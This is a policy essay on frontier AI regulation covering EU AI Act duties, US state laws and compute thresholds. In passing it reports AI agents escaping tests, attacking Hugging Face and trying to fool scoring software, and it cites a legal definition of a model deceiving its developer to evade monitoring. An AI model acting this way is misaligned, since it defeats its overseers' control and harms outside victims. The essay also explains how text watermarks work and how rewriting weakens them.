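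The economic reasoning is sound, because many compliance costs are fixed and so weigh most heavily on small companies. If testing and documentation cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. A licensing system could be worse for newcomers, since established companies have the staff to help write its technical standards and could shape them around their own methods.

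Critics also have reason to be suspicious of the idea's origins. Eight of the 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The paper considered, as one option, requiring a government licence to release, and perhaps even to develop, a frontier model. It also states that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it and that their employers had not endorsed it. An argument can be correct even if it benefits the people who make it, but readers have good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere. Evidence from AISI and METR is more useful than the companies' own statements, although METR depended on OpenAI for access.

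Defenders of the enacted laws reply that these laws exempt most small companies. Hardly any start-up can afford to train a model large enough to be covered, and California reserves its heaviest duties for large developers. Large companies have also resisted some regulation. OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Soares reports that Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models.

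These replies defend the current laws better than they would defend stricter ones. A ban on publishing the parameters of frontier models would protect closed developers from their cheapest competitors, whatever its effect on safety. California's law has applied only since January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects competition. The concern that frontier rules will entrench incumbents is also a forecast, so supporters of the rules can reasonably expect critics to meet the standard of proof they demand.

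### Observations and forecasts

The evidence is uneven, and each part of the debate contains claims that nobody has yet been able to test.

| Subject | Observed by late 2026 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Models can complete simulated attacks on weakly defended networks | They will defeat well-defended organisations without human help |
| Control | Agents have escaped tests and attacked outside companies | Developers will lose control of a model and be unable to regain it |
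| Spread | Open-weight models follow closed ones within months | The lag will keep shrinking |
| Biological weapons | Models from 2025 gave novices no significant advantage in the main laboratory test | Newer models will let novices succeed |
| Competition | Fixed compliance costs weigh more on smaller companies | Frontier laws will noticeably reduce competition |

Ziosi and colleagues call this choice an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may happen first. California has responded by requiring developers to disclose how they manage risks and letting public bodies check what they say. This does relatively little harm if the worst forecasts are wrong, and it produces the evidence needed to judge those forecasts.

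The evidence supports some proposals better than others. The Hugging Face incident strongly supports secure testing and prompt incident reports, because the failures it exposed have already caused harm. Requiring a licence to train a model would impose a much larger burden before anyone knew what the model could do, so supporters of licensing have to rely far more on the right-hand column of the table.

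## What each classification requires of a developer

EU law adds duties as a developer's AI becomes broader and more capable. A company that offers a chatbot must tell users that they are talking to AI and mark the chatbot's text as AI-generated. If the company also trained the general-purpose model behind the chatbot, it must document that model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover only the most capable models, and mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

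### Generative systems

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), two of its four duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems, and two fall on deployers, who use them in their work.

| Who | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | People interact directly with the system, as with a chatbot or voice assistant | Make sure they know it is AI |
| Provider | The system generates or alters audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
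| Deployer | The system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Tell the people concerned |
| Deployer | The output is a deepfake, or certain text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI produced or altered it |

If an audiobook publisher uses a text-to-speech service to imitate a well-known actor, the company behind the service has to mark the recording, and the publisher has to tell listeners that the voice is artificial.

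Developers have two main ways to mark content. They can attach a signed record to the file, which is easy to read but is lost when someone takes a screenshot. They can also hide a watermark in the content. For text, the software can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token, then slightly favour one half. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 from the favoured halves, give or take about 7. If a watermarked text contains 130, software with the key can identify it with little doubt. Rewriting the text removes much of the pattern.

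Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to do it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Selling such a system, putting it into service and using it are all illegal, even if its output is properly marked. The ban applies to pictures, video and audio, and to models of any size, including small image models that frontier rules don't cover.

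It is less clear how the ban applies to a general image generator whose users get around its filters. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the ban as targeting systems designed to make such images. But the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) refers to a system that "generates or manipulates" them and doesn't mention design. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

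Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

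### General-purpose models

A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must prepare two sets of documents. The first describes the model's architecture, training, data, computing and energy use, and the company must give it to the AI Office on request. The second covers the model's intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, and how to integrate it. The company must give this set to businesses that build products on the model, even if they don't ask for it.

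The developer also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. For example, if a newspaper's website has a machine-readable notice reserving its rights over text and data mining, the developer's web crawler must recognise the notice and skip the articles. The developer must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

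Open-source developers have fewer duties. According to the European Commission, they may skip both sets of documents and appointing a representative if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a genuinely free licence and do not charge for the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

Developers of models released before 2 August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

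### Models with systemic risk

Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

- **Evaluation:** test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results.
- **Risk mitigation:** assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- **Incident reports:** track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
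- **Cybersecurity:** protect the model and the computers it runs on.

Developers of models with systemic risk also lose the open-source exemptions. Even if they publish a model's parameters under a free licence, they must manage its risks and write the full documentation that other open-source developers are exempt from writing.

### Multimodal models

No duty under the state frontier laws, Article 50 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models applies just because a model is multimodal. Developers mainly have to document modalities. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model must list its input and output modalities for companies that build on it. California requires frontier developers to publish their models' output modalities.

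Adding a modality can still create work under other rules. A developer that adds image generation to a text chatbot has to mark the pictures as well as the text, and consider the ban on intimate images.

The next table applies the EU rules to the simplest version of each of the six examples. The company that builds the product has the system duties, and the company that trained the model has the model duties.

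| Product | System duties | Model duties |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | None of those above | None |
| Text-to-speech system | Mark the audio | None |
| Speech transcriber | No marking for ordinary transcripts | None |
| Image generator | Mark the pictures | Basic duties, if the model is general-purpose |
| Chatbot on Llama 3.1 405B | Tell users it is AI and mark the text | Basic and systemic-risk duties by August 2027, unless Meta rebuts the presumption |
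| Chatbot on a leading model of late 2026 | Tell users it is AI and mark the text | Basic duties, and very probably systemic-risk duties |

### From training plan to release

Suppose a European company plans to train a dense language model with 300 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 300 billion × 8 trillion = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model will exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

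The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this, which is normally before training starts.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Reserves its chips and settles the training plan |
| By 15 February | Notifies the Commission of an estimated 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, explains the calculation and includes any rebuttal |
| By 15 March, if it follows the Code of Practice and notified on 15 February | Completes a framework for managing systemic risks |
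| Before release | Reports to the AI Office on the model's risks, test results and safeguards |
| After release | Monitors the model and reports serious incidents |

The company could reasonably try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, because its model would probably have far less training compute than the leading models of 2027. But the argument is due with the notification, before the model exists, so the company would have to rely on predicted test results. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, so waiting for an answer before starting safety work would be risky.

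If a developer does not notify the European Commission of a model when it should, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk once it learns of it. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in detail one way to meet the Act's requirements. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta has, still has the same legal duties and must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

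The code turns some vague duties into specific ones. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines that run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the parameters | 5 days |
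| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would not treat signatories as breaking the code if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

### Fines and powers in the EU

The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a developer to fix problems or reduce risks. The Commission can fine a general-purpose model's developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 5% of its turnover.

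The AI Office and national authorities divide the supervision of generative systems. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model in it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, so if a bank built a customer assistant on OpenAI's model, its national authority would supervise it. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a violation continues.

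### The state frontier laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It imposes some duties on every frontier developer and more on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million.

| Duty in California | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | |
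| Add summaries of risk assessments and outside involvement to the transparency report | | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months | | Yes |

According to Goodwin (2025), the basic transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, output modalities, intended uses and restrictions, and a way for users to contact the developer. Little of this concerns catastrophic risk, so a small frontier developer can comply without publishing any safety tests.

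The safety framework requires more, because it has to explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. The law mostly lets the company choose its methods but makes it follow what it has published. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, so the state has less power to act against a small one that fails to report an incident.

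Frontier developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The office must publish anonymised summaries every year starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. If a large developer discovered a reportable incident at noon on 1 March 2027, its report would be due in New York by noon on 4 March and in California by 16 March. The developer would probably investigate once and send similar reports to both states.

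Illinois's law also starts in January 2027. From 2028 it requires annual audits, which California's law does not. An audit could reveal whether a company follows its published framework, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

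### An attack that California's law did not cover

SB 53 had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter SB 1047 instead.

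The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the state's answer. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of that.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents' attempt to fool the scoring software resembles this, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that agents capable of breaking into another company show such a risk, though the state evidently wasn't persuaded. The law was meant to provide early warning, but it led to no mandatory report on this incident, one of the clearest warnings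 so far.

### Federal action without a frontier law

The United States has no federal frontier AI statute, but on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a classified set of tests for identifying "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can join a voluntary programme that gives the government up to 30 days of access before a wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after industry objected. The order does not require government approval before release.

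Secret tests are more secure because they reveal less about what the government can detect. However, a developer can't calculate in advance whether it will cross a secret threshold, though it can for a public one such as 10^26 FLOP. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) raises similar concerns about subjectivity and accountability.

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power it already had under export controls, which restrict foreign access to American technology. Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they directed the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June.

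On 26 June, more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. By then, American customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days because of a rule aimed at foreigners. Organisations outside the United States still faced limits on Mythos 5.

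The suspension was not based on a compute threshold or a failure to file documents. A developer could comply with every state law and still have to withdraw a model.

In September, the White House returned to a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No one can use the accord itself to force the companies to keep these promises. An external auditor could still be valuable, depending on its access and whether it publishes its findings.

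### Enforcement by December 2026

By early December 2026, the European Commission's only known enforcement against developers of general-purpose models was requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked how the largest companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release.

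On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about incidents in which agents had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and did not know how many had affected Europe. She added that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A reporting duty is of limited use in such cases, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

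Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information.

Any case would probably depend on whether the AI Act's exemption for models still in research and development covers the incidents. Some lawyers think it does. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

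The Commission's position makes practical sense, since the victims of an attack suffer the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. It is harder to reconcile with the exemption, because breaking into another company is not how a model is normally placed on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case over any model involved in an attack that was already available in Europe. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from such a model's development as well as its use. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, so the Commission can compare their conduct with their commitments. If either company challenges a fine, the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

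The ban on intimate images also had a slow start. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, UA.News' summary of a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

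The AI Office is also short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's regulation, compliance and AI safety teams now have a total of 72 people, who must also supervise many of the chatbots and image generators built on those models.

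## Where the dividing lines misclassify models

A compute threshold misclassifies a model when training compute poorly predicts the model's ability, or when its ability poorly predicts the harm it could do. Even defenders of thresholds recommend them only as a first filter. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws could cover more than 200 models by 2030, many unremarkable by then, and it may already leave out some of the strongest models of 2026.

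### Two links, two sources of error

Lawmakers care about risk, which is very hard to measure, so they use ability as a stand-in for risk and compute as a stand-in for ability. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with several layers of stand-ins easily drift from their purpose.

A correlation measures how closely two things move together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between compute and ability, and also 0.8 between ability and risk. If compute affects risk only through ability, the simplest statistical model gives a correlation between compute and risk of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is weaker than either of the other two.

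Training compute is a poor guide to a model's ability when the developer trains it inefficiently or unusually well. Two equally capable models can also pose different risks, because they can differ in ways that training compute doesn't measure: their safety training, who has access to them, and how well their likely targets can defend themselves.

### The case for compute

The best argument for compute thresholds is practical. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no other measure currently has so many of the features a regulator needs. A developer can easily calculate training compute and can estimate it before training starts, so it can set up strong security against theft before the model exists. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. And because ten times the compute costs about ten times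 as much, most universities and start-ups would fall below a high threshold.

Training compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could make a model do badly on a benchmark without making it less capable, but cutting training compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard that as gradual progress, not evasion.

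Heim and Koessler argue that compute should be used only to identify which models deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. The EU's Digital Services Act works similarly, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. By that standard, compute alone can justify a duty to notify the government, but it could hardly justify a permanent ban on releasing a model.

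Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that these thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, she headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in how governments regulate models. Cohere summarised her essay for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

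Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws count training operations. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon therefore has about 22 times as many parameters but used only about 5 times as much compute. BLOOM, another of Hooker's examples of a large model outperformed by a smaller one, has 176 billion parameters but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens. That took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama 3 8B. Hooker's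 examples show that efficiency matters, but they make compute look like a worse predictor of ability than it is.

Her other objections are stronger:

- Improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, an estimate that Heim and Koessler also cite. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.
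- Researchers can predict a model's average error from its compute fairly well, but not which abilities will appear at which scale. No government has explained why its line is at 10^25 or 10^26 and not somewhere else.
- Models that cover many languages need more compute to reach the same quality in each, so a single threshold can penalise a developer for serving more people.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a very crude guide to risk, so the disagreement is mostly about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Her criticism would be a very strong objection to a law that imposed severe restrictions based on compute alone, but the EU lets developers contest the classification and the American states mainly require disclosure.

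Models wrongly left out are a more serious problem for Heim and Koessler's filter argument than models wrongly included. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of Hooker's complaints are out of date. She objected that no model in use had reached the American threshold, but Grok 3 reached it in 2025. She also objected that nobody had specified how to count operations, which the European Commission has since done in detail.

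Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute is also outdated. They recommended this partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, but developers have since shifted much more of their effort to post-training, including reinforcement learning.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP and that many used considerably less. The figure reportedly includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers only "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, could be above 10^26. He guesses that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 are below it.

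If he is right, Claude Opus 4.6 is not a frontier model under California's law, even though only Mythos Preview outperformed it in the UK AI Security Institute's first published results on the simulated network attack. Anthropic's statement also makes it less certain that Claude Fable 5.2 is above the states' threshold. Informal guesses of 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 may be too high, at least for Anthropic's models.

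### Too many models above the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers spend more and chips improve. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses three scenarios to project how many notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP.

| Scenario | Models by the start of 2027 | Models by 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
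|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

Epoch AI first projected the largest training run of each year from investment, chip performance and training time. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year, from an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 in February 2025 to nearly 10^30 FLOP by early 2030. A model just above the states' threshold would then have used about a ten-thousandth as much training compute as the largest model.

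The projection could be too low because it leaves out models that developers never announce and counts a model and its variants as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one model because R1 is V3 with further training.

Later evidence suggests that the forecast is more likely to be too high than too low. The median scenario assumes that notable model releases grow by 18% a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Anthropic's statement also suggests that some leading developers cross 10^26 less often than outsiders expected. Even the conservative scenario, though, puts far more models above the threshold in 2030 than the handful it originally covered.

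Falling prices will also bring smaller developers over the 10^26 FLOP threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computation costs roughly $140 million. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $19 million in six years, which many medium-sized companies could afford.

A developer whose model is wrongly included faces a far heavier burden in the EU than in California, where a small company would mostly have to publish a basic transparency report. Sexton cites a projection that 357 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation adds that covering ordinary models makes rules meant to be exceptional less targeted.

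### Cheaper training

Dangerous models can fall below the line as training becomes more efficient. If developers need g times less compute each year for the same result, a result that costs 10^26 FLOP today will cost this much after t years:

C = 10^26 / g^t

Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 across existing studies, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60.

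| Efficiency gain per year | Compute after one year (FLOP) | Compute after three years (FLOP) | Time until it falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be below the EU's 10^25 threshold within about two years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, an equally capable model would be only a few times above the Commission's 10^23 line for general-purpose models after three years.

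The lower figures in the table may be unreliable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. A developer with a small budget therefore can't estimate the compute it needs by dividing the leaders' compute by their efficiency gain.

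Whether these lower-compute models are misclassified depends on the purpose of the law. If "frontier" means the best models available at the time, a model released in three years that only matches today's leaders will probably be well behind, and the law rightly leaves it out. But if the law is meant to prevent a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, that model is as dangerous when trained with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP as an equally capable earlier model trained with 10^26, unless society's defences have improved.

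This ambiguity makes a threshold hard to update. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while the growing number of covered models is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler accept that the right direction isn't obvious. Repeatedly lowering the threshold also has a practical limit. *The Closing Window* notes that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and if a single consumer graphics chip were enough, limits based on compute would probably stop working.

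### Distilled models

A distilled model can fall below a threshold that its parent exceeds. Suppose a company has a model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 500 billion parameters per token. The company uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens of examples, then trains a dense 30-billion-parameter model on them.

- Writing the examples takes 2 × 500 billion × 2 trillion = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Training the small model takes 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

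The total of about 2.4 × 10^24 is below both thresholds because the EU doesn't count the parent's training and New York has dropped its rule on distilled models. The European Commission can still classify the small model by its abilities, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out, but the American state laws don't provide for this.

A small model distilled from a larger one isn't necessarily as dangerous as its parent. A company might train it only on customer-service conversations, which would teach it little about hacking. A regulator who automatically gave every distilled model its parent's status would still misclassify some models, by treating them as more dangerous than they are.

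### More computing when the model answers

Developers can also improve results by having a model do more work on each question. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a working attack on a piece of software, and an attacker can test each attempt automatically. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 will work is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

With 100 billion active parameters and a million tokens per attempt, all 50 attempts would take about 10^19 FLOP. That is a millionth of the EU's threshold, and none of it is training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, finds that existing compute thresholds don't count any compute used this way, though it still considers them a useful way to pick out models for attention. Fifty attempts help much less when nobody can tell which answer is right, and not at all if the model's chance of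 success is zero.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the less capable GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because it put more of its effort into post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI had roughly estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, was above the European threshold but below the one California adopted the following month.

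### Narrow biological models

The lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order produced errors in both directions. According to Hooker, xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded the threshold by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Meta's science model Galactica-120B could also work with biological sequences, but they were not the main part of its training data, so the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, would probably have applied instead. A developer could deliberately qualify for the higher threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

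Tests of general ability could also miss a dangerous specialised model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, bases its definition of frontier AI on general benchmarks and acknowledges this gap.

### How an assessor would notice

An assessor can detect each of these errors by comparing compute with test results, but not from the compute figure alone. Each error needs a different follow-up.

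| Error | Typical sign | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful training | Compute above the line, but scores well below the current leaders | Retest with fine-tuning and tools, in case the first test missed some ability |
| Efficient training | Compute below the line, but scores level with models above it | Use unpublished questions to rule out memorised answers |
| Distillation | A small model that shares a larger one's phrasing and mistakes | Ask where the training data came from, and test for the parent's dangerous abilities |
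| Heavy inference | Scores that keep rising with the number of tokens or attempts allowed | Test with a budget that a well-funded attacker could afford |
| Narrow model | Low scores, or none, on general benchmarks | Have specialists test it in its own field |

The signs in the second and third rows are the hardest to find, because the developer of a model below the line may have no duty to give an assessor anything.

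### Alternatives to compute

Lawmakers could use several other criteria, alone or together with compute.

| Basis for the rule | What it catches | What it misses | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Efficient, distilled and reasoning models | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Developers and expert testing bodies |
| Size of the developer | A large company's models, whatever their compute | Dangerous models from small companies | Regulators with access to company accounts |
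| Definition updated by an agency | New risks, once the agency has recognised them | Changes between updates | An agency with technical staff and legal authority |
| Rules on use | Fraud, discrimination and abusive images made with any model | Harm during development, and offenders whom the law can't reach | Courts and regulators of particular industries |

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what lawmakers want to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts general-purpose AI as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It also quotes a newer definition from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, under which a frontier model must outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose the best of those older models scores 50 on a general index and today's leader scores 65. A new model that scores 55 is a frontier model now,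 but once the leader has been widely deployed for a year, a model will need more than 65. The Forum's 2023 definition was less workable because a model stopped meeting it on the day it was released.

Capability tests come late, however, and their results depend on the tester's skill and budget. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason not to test thoroughly. Compute and capability tests therefore work better together. Compute gives early warning, and tests can then identify models that the compute threshold wrongly included or left out, provided the regulator may also test models below it.

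Hooker proposes keeping a threshold up to date by adjusting it automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, and by making compute one part of an index with other measures. A percentage would limit the regulator's workload, but the number of models covered would depend on which ones officials count. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which it considered 156 notable. The top 5% would be 16 models in the larger group and 8 in the smaller. A percentage would also cover some models even if none that year was dangerous, and could miss dangerous models in a year when there were many.

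Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for **rules tied to the developer** in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Their rules would apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, and would regulate how those companies manage risk as a whole. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributor notes in Ziosi and colleagues' report, though large developers would bear most of the burden of such rules.

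Spending is easy to check in a company's accounts, and a company can't escape the rules by training a slightly smaller model. The main danger is assuming that only rich companies can build dangerous models. A result that costs $140 million today would cost about $5 million in three years if efficiency improved threefold each year, and about $2 million if chip prices also fell at the rate given above. A company could spend that much without coming near a billion-dollar threshold.

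An agency could keep the definition current, because it can change a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law, and its staff can specialise. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Sexton also favours a flexible federal definition that draws on CAISI's advice.

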